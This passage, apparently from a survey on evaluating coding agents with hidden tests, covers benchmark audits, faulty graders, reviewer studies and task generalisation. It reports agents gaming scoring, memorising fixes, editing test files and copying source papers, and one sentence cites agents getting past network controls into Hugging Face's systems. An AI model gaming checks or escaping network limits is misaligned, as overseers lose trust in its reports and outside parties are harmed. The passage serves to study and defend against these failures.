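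A gap between visible and hidden scores also doesn't show that chasing visible tests made the program worse. If the visible score rises from 60% to 100% while the hidden score rises from 20% to 35%, the gap grows from 40 points to 65 even though the program has improved. The lookup-table run did make the program worse, because the search discarded a compiler that half worked. "Reward hacking" describes that run well but is misleading for most of the gap. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because stricter monitoring might stop an agent from memorising test answers but won't help one that can't make the parts of a database work together.

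### Showing the agent some of the tests

Evaluators could avoid the problem by showing the agent no tests, but human engineers run tests as they work, and an agent that can't may need instructions so detailed that they give away much of the solution. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates feedback from scoring. Its 20 tasks would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Most come with visible checks that the agent can use freely, while stricter hidden checks decide the score. A few have no visible tests because the specification describes the required output precisely enough for the agent to check its own work.

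None of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold solved more than 30% of the tasks. The models dated from the first half of 2026 or earlier and included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failures, and it flagged some weakness in validation in 524 of them. That suggests better testing could have exposed the faults before submission, though the agent might not have been able to fix them. Because the flag applies to nearly every failure, it explains little about any one of them. GPT-5.5 named poor self-checking as the main cause in only 4% of cases, compared with 42% for code that didn't work and 31% for running out of time.

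The hidden checks also helped protect against cheating. In 10.2% of the 1,300 runs, the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to get around the scoring, but none of the attempts that Desai and colleagues identified earned a passing score. They treat the rate as a lower bound, since an agent can overfit the visible tests without leaving a trace. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A company whose only check is a set of tests that the agent can read and edit would have less protection.

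### Reviewers

A reviewer can notice things that tests don't measure. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge without changes.

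Four of the 15 pull requests had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. One was missing core functionality that the maintainers' tests didn't cover. The reviewers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, whereas a maintainer typically took 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch. By that estimate the agent's work still saved time, but how much is uncertain because the estimate is rough and covers only four cases. Both projects also had unusually high standards.

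METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which four real maintainers, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged, and the models' scores averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

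The study shows that passing hidden tests is a weaker result than it sounds, but it doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The models are also old now, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

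Reviewers may give very little feedback. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Most of the time the maintainer gave no reason, which would leave an agent with little information about what to fix. The reasons given ranged from failed builds to a sense that the code looked AI-generated.

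Some projects are handing part of their code review to AI. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers. The design follows a system at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

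The experiments in Cuadron and Gupta are a reason to limit such approval to low-risk changes. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them correct, and could write and run their own tests. Their judgments were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

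None of these reviewers would score above 15 on VerifierBench's formula, compared with 62.1 for the best model at writing verifiers. The difficulty of the cases may explain much of the difference. The wrong implementations in the review experiment were mistakes that an agent had submitted as finished work, while VerifierBench includes easier errors such as half-completed solutions. The lower figure is probably more relevant for a reviewer whose job is to catch what the agent missed.

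### Users and failures after release

A user who can answer questions can clarify what the specification left open, such as where to save a file. A user who tries the product can also notice that something is wrong without knowing why. To imitate such a user, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent one message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed it one repair attempt. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model.

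The message did not say what had failed. For the two models tested on this point, naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the original message for about three rounds. With repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Occasional false alarms did little harm, lowering completion by at most 2 points when the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten.

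Hidden tests triggered the message, so it arrived after every failure and before the next request. Real users will miss some faults and find others late, so they should expect a smaller gain.

Faults that everyone overlooks may appear after release. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by humans in the same open-source projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests as for the humans'. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent that wrote it.

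These figures come from real use, which no benchmark can match, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of ability. Agents and humans may have taken on different kinds of work, and a fault counts only if somebody notices it and fixes it. The information comes too late for the agent to improve the original submission, though it can improve the next version.

A company can turn such failures into tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a method for building agents in which tests are written before users encounter failures. One coding agent converts a written specification into tests and hides 30% to 60% of them. A second revises the new agent's prompt until the new agent passes the visible tests. The hidden tests then show whether the prompt also handles cases it wasn't fitted to.

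Rehan tried this on four customer-service and office agents. Eleven of twelve attempts at the first version passed all the visible tests, and these agents passed 97% of the hidden ones. When the specifications changed, only seven of twelve attempts succeeded, and those passed 78% of the hidden tests. The hidden tests are mostly rewordings and variations of the visible ones, and the same coding agent writes both sets. If it misreads the specification, both sets may contain the same mistake.

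The method includes a way to look for gaps in the visible tests that can be used in deployment. Another agent writes deliberately faulty versions of the finished prompt, such as one that lets customers skip an identity check, which the visible tests should catch. The tests caught 86% to 100% of these versions. This check needs no reference answer, but it covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to list.

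For research, Rehan keeps the hidden tests fixed and hidden throughout a trial. In production, when a hidden test fails, it becomes visible and the coding agent revises the prompt until the test passes. This is sensible engineering, because the test then guards against the same fault in every later version. But if the team keeps moving failed tests to the visible set without writing new hidden ones, the hidden set shrinks to the cases the agent already passes, and the score on it rises even if the agent is no better on anything new.

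## When a score on hidden tests can be trusted

A score on hidden tests can be trusted when the tests follow from the specification and passing them requires the intended skill. Hiding the tests from both the agent and its developers does not guarantee a correct score. The tests may require something that the specification leaves out, or miss faults that a user would notice. The agent may also reach the right answer without using the intended skill.

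### Hidden cases and hidden requirements

*Relic* states the first condition: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." The sentence comes from an audit of CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add interacting features to the same software project. Suppose a specification requires a program to handle JSON and CSV, two common data formats. An unseen JSON file is a fair hidden test, but a file in YAML, a third format, is not, because the specification doesn't require YAML support.

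One CooperBench task had this fault. In another, a setting was named `compress` in the specification but `compression` in the tests. A third required error handling, but its tests accepted only the words "Editing failed". The auditors found 38 such problems. CooperBench scores features in pairs, so one faulty feature can spoil several results. The 38 problems affected 183 of the 652 pairs. The auditors classed 111 of these pairs as definitely defective. Most of the others were ambiguous, meaning the specification allowed two readings but the tests accepted only one.

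The auditors had an interest in the outcome because they were also testing their own system on CooperBench. It passed 21 of the 183 excluded pairs, failed 123 and had no official verdict on the other 39, so excluding them helped it reach its published 79.1%. But an honest audit would also exclude mostly pairs that the system failed, since agents should fail tests for requirements they were never given. The published list of faults is better evidence of whether the exclusions were justified than the pass rates are, because readers can check each entry.

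A specification does not have to spell everything out. *TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, notes that task authors routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer, which is harmless when author and reader share the same background. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of finding and fixing bugs, uses the rule that any reasonable fix should pass the hidden tests. A test may require the exact wording of an error message only if the project treats that wording as fixed.

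Cuadron and Gupta turned a similar rule into a procedure. Three models from different developers read each specification alongside the existing code and the hidden tests, but without the reference fix. A specification entered the benchmark only if all three judged that a competent engineer could learn from it all the behaviour that the tests require. The 4,404 accepted specifications include 575 that no model had solved in blind attempts, so the procedure did not simply discard whatever was hard. Its weakness, which Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge, is that the writers and reviewers had all seen the hidden tests. They may therefore have found a vague sentence clear because they already knew what it was supposed to mean.

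### Two audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI has checked two well-known benchmarks against this condition, and both did badly. The first audit, from February 2026, examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set, but the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

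The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a detail of the original programmer's solution. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description. The test file imports that function by name, so a correct solution without it fails before any test has run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the original change to one maths library fixed three reported bugs, and the tests check all three even though the task description covers only one.

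Hidden tests can reward a model for having memorised the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed the task.

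The later audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, where the added lists of requirements and interfaces should have prevented such faults. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. From these two counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and therefore withdrew its recommendation.

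In one of the broken tasks, the agent has to turn entries in a table of contents into lines of Markdown, a simple text format. The instructions specify the spacing down to the character. With ␣ standing for a leading space, this is an example from the instructions, followed by the line that the hidden tests require:

```
instructions:   ␣| Chapter 1 | 1
hidden tests:   ␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
```

An agent that follows the instructions exactly fails the task.

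The 30% is a rough figure. It omits any fault that the filter missed, because only the 286 filtered tasks were reviewed closely. The two groups of reviewers also disagreed about how often the tests check too little. The engineers chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model scored 80.3% on the public set. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for at most 70 percentage points, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. In others, the model may have guessed or memorised a detail that the task didn't state.

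### Tests and graders that accept wrong work

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for patches that had passed SWE-bench without fixing the problem. They had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the reference fix and the agents' patches that had passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

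In one task, a function had to fit a curve to two columns of data even when values were missing. The original test removed values from both columns at once. One agent's patch passed this test, but the function stopped with an error when only one column had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues found 36 SWE-bench tasks with inadequate tests. They also found that the benchmark's scoring program misread test logs, in one case recording a line of description as the name of a test. After they repaired both kinds of fault, 345 patches that had counted as successes turned out to be wrong, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The systems that had ranked first and second on the Verified leaderboard were now tied for first. The 345 is a minimum, since a patch that passes the extra tests may still be wrong.

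A fault in the scoring software can do far more damage than a weak test. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one that affected τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by changing records in a database. τ-bench's grader works out what the database should look like by resetting it and carrying out the reference solution, then leaves it in that state. This does no harm in τ-bench's own program, which records the agent's result before the reset and uses the first score. But Chen's separate testing program scored each conversation again after it had ended, when the database already held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared that result with itself.

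Chen corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. Across 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. If the correction only turned passes into failures, the faulty scoring had passed about 83% of the runs that failed under the corrected scoring. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points depending on the agent, and this difference changed which agent ranked first.

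This error would not have been visible in a table of results, because 94% is a believable score. One easy safeguard is to give the grader work that is known to be wrong and check whether the grader rejects it. Chen's audit combines such tests with checks that scoring leaves the database unchanged. Chen planted 63 faults in three scoring systems, and the full set of checks caught 56 of them. None of the checks detected a grader that was too lenient about numbers.

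### The arithmetic of faulty tests

The combined effect of these errors on a score is simple to calculate. Let c be the true solve rate, the share of attempts that really complete the task. Let s be the share of correct attempts that the tests wrongly reject, and l the share of incorrect attempts that they wrongly accept. Then:

observed pass rate = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)l

Take an agent that truly solves 80% of tasks, with s = 0.15 and l = 0.1:

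- correct and accepted: 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68
- wrong and accepted: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- observed pass rate: 0.68 + 0.02 = 0.70

Suppose hidden tests reject a share s = 15% of correct solutions and accept a share l = 10% of incorrect ones. An agent that truly solves 80% of tasks would then score 0.68 + 0.02 = 70%, ten points too low, while an agent that truly solves 20% would score 0.17 + 0.08 = 25%, five points too high. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of l / (s + l), here 40%, so scores are too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones.

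The errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. The formula is equivalent to l + c(1 − s − l), so each point of true difference adds only 1 − s − l, or 0.75, points to the measured difference. A true lead of ten points is measured as 7.5. Adding more tasks of the same quality reduces random variation but not this distortion.

An evaluator who knew s and l could correct the score by solving for c: (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.80. In practice these rates are hard to get. OpenAI's 30% is not an estimate of s, because it includes tests that are too lenient and because an overly strict test still accepts some correct solutions. The value of l also depends on what counts as correct. It is higher if a correct patch must be one that a maintainer would merge, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed.

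A further difficulty is that s and l can differ between agents. Suppose two agents both truly solve 80% of tasks, but one remembers enough unstated details from its training data to bring its s down from 0.15 to 0.05. It scores 78% and the other scores 70%. A reader would see an eight-point lead where there is no difference in ability. (Wrongful rejections also make an agent's stated confidence look too high.)

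### Scores earned without the intended skill

A benchmark can have flawless tests and still fail the second condition. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call this condition protocol validity: a score supports a claim about a capability only if the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success. In their account, a violation usually has three steps. The evaluation exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers but makes no use of it has not inflated its score. They measure the inflation as:

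G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. To measure G, an evaluator has to close the shortcut and rerun or rescore the task, or find comparable runs in which the agent didn't use the shortcut.

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks, using GPT-5.5 to judge whether each score was misleading. The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, where 67.0% of 494 passing runs had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. AutoLab had a similar rate, 66.7%, but on only 36 runs. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and several had no misleading scores. The rates can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because for five of them, including the three SWE-bench sets, the researchers had selected runs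 that already looked suspicious.

The Frontier Science figure is more likely to be too low than too high. In a hand-labelled sample of the runs, the judge missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions.

Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, and it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest value came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The lowest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. These five cases show how bad the problem can get, but they were chosen because a comparison existed, so they are little help in estimating how inflated an ordinary benchmark is.

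Finding the source paper isn't always cheating, since a company may want an agent that can search the scientific literature. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can derive the result alone. The evaluator can fix this by blocking access to the paper or by changing what they claim the score shows.

Inflation can also be tiny. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, where some pages give away the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction made in March 2026, after a better detection system flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. G was therefore 1 − 8/11 = 0.27 on the flagged questions, but they were such a small part of the benchmark that the overall score only fell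 from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 5 of 11 flagged answers were still correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

For single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. This takes less compute, but the reruns suggest it also removes credit for questions the model could have answered honestly. Neither method corrects for leaks that the detection system missed.

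### Separating the running of tests from the judging

Securing a coding benchmark is harder than blocking a web page, because grading a program usually means running it, and a running program can interfere with the system measuring it. Agents have also searched for answers well outside their tasks. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) cite an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got past network controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material related to their tasks.

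Their remedy, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. One of their examples is a task to extend a small programming language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` picks out every second letter and returns "ace". In a typical benchmark, the agent's code runs in the same place as the test that decides whether it passed. SplitBench instead works as follows:

1. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment with no network access.
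2. It sends that environment the expression, but not the answer.
3. The agent's code runs and returns a value.
4. A trusted program outside the environment, which holds the expected answer, compares the two and gives the verdict.

A false report of success has no effect here because the trusted program checks only the value. SplitBench also uses a new environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark ran together, so nothing left behind by one test or group can affect the next.

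Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. AI agents did most of the conversion, at a median cost of about $10 per task, and it succeeded for 180 tasks. The researchers had two agents attempt the tasks and graded the same finished files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Five of the 18 disagreements arose because the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In another twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. The last came from a program whose result depended on timing.

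High agreement shows that conversion preserved the original verdicts, including any wrong ones, but it does not measure security. The researchers tested that separately, using 429 attacks on the grading that the AI agents had devised while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers included a converted task only if it rejected its attacks.

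In a second, more informative experiment, a fresh attacker, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to pass each task without solving it. In its best-informed condition, it could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts it completed in that condition, or 75%.

Across both conditions of that experiment, the attacker got 64 unsolved tasks past the grader. None of these passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 47 of them, spread over 34 tasks, the original tests were too weak to distinguish a solution from a non-solution. Most of the rest relied on answers that were already public. A secure grader therefore helps considerably with the second condition for trusting a score but not with the first, because SplitBench will still accept wrong work if the original test accepts it.

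### Secrecy does not make tasks realistic

If an evaluator meets both conditions with a fully private set of tasks, the score is a reliable measure of performance on those tasks. They may still look nothing like a customer's intended work, because their realism depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, not on who has seen them. A bank with forty-year-old code in another language would learn no more from a private set of Python bug fixes than from a public one.

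Some measures that protect a score also make the tasks less realistic. A fair hidden test needs a fairly complete specification, but real users write short requests and expect the agent to ask about the rest or work it out. When Deng and colleagues removed SWE-bench Pro's requirements and interfaces, scores dropped partly because the tests rejected acceptable solutions. The agents may also have had real difficulty with vague requests, which a customer would want to know about. A fixed set of tests written for one solution cannot separate these two causes, because a vague request has several acceptable answers.

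Security measures are a sensible way to protect the measurement, but they also make the test a little less like real work. SplitBench could not include tasks that end in a running service or set a target for speed, although both are ordinary jobs for a programmer. It also switches off the model provider's web search by default, which a deployed agent would often have.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

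A common argument for private tests is that they stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 60 benchmarks of language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. To measure it, they take the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is its expected random variation:

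R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Public and private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation. The most consistent predictors were age and number of test questions, with more saturation in older benchmarks and in those with fewer questions.

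This is weak evidence about secrecy because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and comparing so few with the other 56 could easily miss a real difference. All 60 were text benchmarks and only some involved agents, so the result may not apply to tasks such as software repair.

The finding about size is also partly built into the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had √n questions instead of n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%. With 400 questions, the standard error is 0.103, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error is 0.046, R is 0.87 and the index is 0.47, which counts as moderate. More questions do help to tell models apart, but the formula made the study very likely to find that larger tests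 are less saturated.

Saturation and contamination are different problems, so even a much larger comparison would not show that secrecy is pointless. If models master the tasks, even a perfectly secret benchmark will saturate, as it should. Secrecy can prevent the kind of memorisation that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but developers can still improve their systems on the general type of question or tune them to the scores they receive. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend refreshing tasks and rotating hidden subsets instead of relying on privacy alone.

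### The cost of keeping outsiders away

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Yu and colleagues could discover 345 wrong patches because SWE-bench publishes its tests and reference fixes, and many developers publish their agents' patches. OpenAI could show that a hidden test required an extra space because it had the test. The CooperBench audit compared the public instructions with the tests line by line. If all of that material had been private, outsiders would have seen only a score and mistaken each fault for a failure or success of the agent.

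Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks in the same way as the public ones that OpenAI audited, so they may well have a similar share of faults, but no outsider can check. The held-out scores are better protected against overfitting than the public ones but less well protected against bad tests, and nobody outside the company can tell which problem is larger.

The published figures suggest that faulty tests often deserve more attention than they get. Faults affected about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 28% of CooperBench's pairs, whereas correcting for leaks changed the BrowseComp scores by less than a point. Frontier Science is a clear counterexample, because access to published answers accounted for much of its score. Which problem is larger depends on how easily the answers can reach an agent or its training data, and on how carefully people have checked the tests.

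Evaluators can publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. In SplitBench, only a random seed and the hidden data, such as expected answers and unreleased test inputs, need to stay secret. The grading code can be public, so outsiders can check it for the kind of errors Chen found. But they can't find the extra space in an expected answer this way, because expected answers stay hidden.

Publishing a sample of complete tasks, as Pigott did with 24 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100, helps outsiders check for faulty tasks. If the evaluator picks the sample at random, its fault rate is evidence of the rate among the tasks that remain hidden. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were faulty, roughly the rate in SWE-bench Pro. The chance that a sample of 24 would include none of them is less than one in a thousand. With only 10 faulty tasks, that chance is 6%. A careful outside review of the 24 tasks could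 therefore rule out the worst fault rates while the other 76 stayed private. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator that the sample was random and that nobody had cleaned it up before release.

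## What counts as an unseen task family

Whether a score on hidden tests carries over to other kinds of task depends on how much the test tasks differed from everything that shaped the agent. A task can be new in that nobody has set it before, yet closely resemble fifty others that the agent's developer practised on. To distinguish such tasks from unfamiliar kinds of task, evaluators need a unit larger than the single task.

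### From a single task to a domain

Rai tested tool selection in a simulated office with 42 tools for billing, chat, calendars and other work. A task in such an office might be to add up the unpaid invoices of a customer called Acme for March and post the total in the finance channel. Five terms describe where this task belongs:

- An instance is one concrete task with its own data and its own right answer, such as the one about Acme.
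- A template is a pattern with blanks that produces instances: add up [customer]'s unpaid invoices for [month] and post the total in [channel].
- A task family is a group of tasks that share a structure, tools and a way of being solved, and differ in their details. One template can make up a family, and so can several templates that need the same method.
- The environment here is the simulated office. For other tasks it might be a website, a code repository or a game.
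- A domain is a broad area of work, such as office administration or web browsing.

A family is unseen if nobody used any of its members to train, tune or select the system under test.

Task families and environments can vary independently. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent trained to book flights on Delta's website that must then use Frontier's. The environment is new, but the task family is the same. A single environment, such as an office, can also contain dozens of task families.

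Suppose the invoice template produces six instances, and an evaluator tosses a coin to assign each one to the practice set or the hidden set. The probability that all six land in the same set is 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%, so with 21 such templates, about 20 would have instances in both sets. A developer who learns from the practice tasks that the billing tool returns amounts in cents can add a line about it to the prompt, and the score on the hidden tasks will rise too. No hidden answer has leaked, but the higher score shows only that the agent can do a familiar job with different names and numbers.

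A system can fail even on new instances of a task it was trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained game-playing programs on 500 computer-generated levels of a game and tested them on other levels of the same game. Most had overfitted badly, and some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Holding out instances can therefore expose a system that has only memorised its practice material, but passing such a test doesn't show whether the system can play a different game.

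### What each kind of claim requires

How different the hidden tasks must be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality and specifies what a benchmark's makers should hold out for each. It also sorts 17 agent benchmarks into these levels.

| Level | Example of what the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
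|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | US grade-school maths problems | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Booking a flight, even after the website changes | Samples that differ from the practice ones | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Of the 17 benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues assessed, only 5 had or planned a held-out set at the right level of generality. Seven had no held-out set and no plan for one, and the other five had or planned one at too low a level. Many benchmark papers did not state a level, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess some of them. A benchmark that they judged domain-general might have met the standard if they had judged it task-specific.

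"AI Agents That Matter" gives an example of what a missing held-out set can hide. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. Its top agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This was reasonable engineering, because the developers wanted to combine procedures for tasks known in advance. But a company looking for an agent to work on other websites would have learned little from the 35.8%.

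Some newer benchmarks separate their task sets more fully. SWE-bench Pro's three sets share no repositories, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in 2026, has hidden games that its makers deliberately made unlike the public ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting by environment as well as by task, so that an agent trained on WebArena would ideally be tested on different websites and types of task.

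Testing the same scaffold across domains is still rare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 11 of the 13 scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had run on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether those 11 would work on anything else.

Researchers also lack a shared vocabulary for describing generality. Zhang and colleagues found papers that claimed it over different ranges of tasks: handling objects in various indoor settings, handling them both indoors and outdoors, and web tasks in travel, information and shopping. They propose that each paper place its claim in a hierarchy, such as "web, travel, ticket booking", perhaps based on an official classification of industries. This would make claims easier to compare, but industries group work by its purpose, while a task family depends on how the work is done. Adding up a hospital's invoices and adding up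 a publisher's would fall under different industries but belong to the same task family.

### Unseen by whom?

Zhang and colleagues define generalisation mainly by what is absent from an agent's fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a model after its first, broad training. The other three ways a task family can already be familiar are through the broad training, the work of the scaffold's author, and the choice of which version to report.

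A model may have already seen the task family in its broad training. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of grid puzzles. The prompt presented the grids as numbers, without the benchmark's name or the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour scheme. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not that it had seen the particular test puzzles.

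Later training can cover a task family so densely that almost nothing in it is new. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The training data then contains close matches for each test puzzle, even though none has leaked. The Foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether by accident or design. Its evidence is that the model knew the puzzles' colour scheme, which it could also have learned from ordinary web pages about them.

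Whether a task family is unseen also depends on what the scaffold's developers have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build scaffolds with three public ARC-AGI-3 games in mind, then tested them on all the public games. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The Foundation concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. However, neither of these games is among the three it lists as targets, so the example is better evidence of uneven transfer than of no transfer.

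The last kind of exposure comes from choosing which scores to report. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one model on every public game, used a second model to rerun the games where the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. They fixed this rule in advance, but it relies on privileged information, because a game's score depends on how many actions humans needed.

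François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, drew a broader distinction in 2019 between tasks that are new to a system and tasks that are also new to its developer. A task is new to the system if the system has never encountered anything like it. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires that the task be new to the developer too, because a developer who knows what is coming can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In STeP, opening a Reddit profile might have been new to the language model, but the person who wrote the procedure had already worked out how to do it.

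The Foundation applies the stricter standard to its official leaderboard. It lists general-purpose models that, as far as it can tell, nobody has prepared for the games, and it lists custom scaffolds separately. This standard is stricter than necessary for a company that wants an agent to process its own invoices. As long as new invoices resemble the ones in the test, it doesn't matter to the company whether the developer anticipated the job. Developer novelty matters when somebody claims that an agent will handle work nobody has foreseen.

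Careful authors specify in what sense their test tasks are new. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reports an agent that completed every level of all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but claims only that the public set is saturated. The underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games, and Rodionov did not test the agent on hidden ones. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 track and states that the model's weights were not trained on the test games. The individual games were therefore new to the system, but Frieder had designed it for games of this type.

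### A new issue and a renamed template

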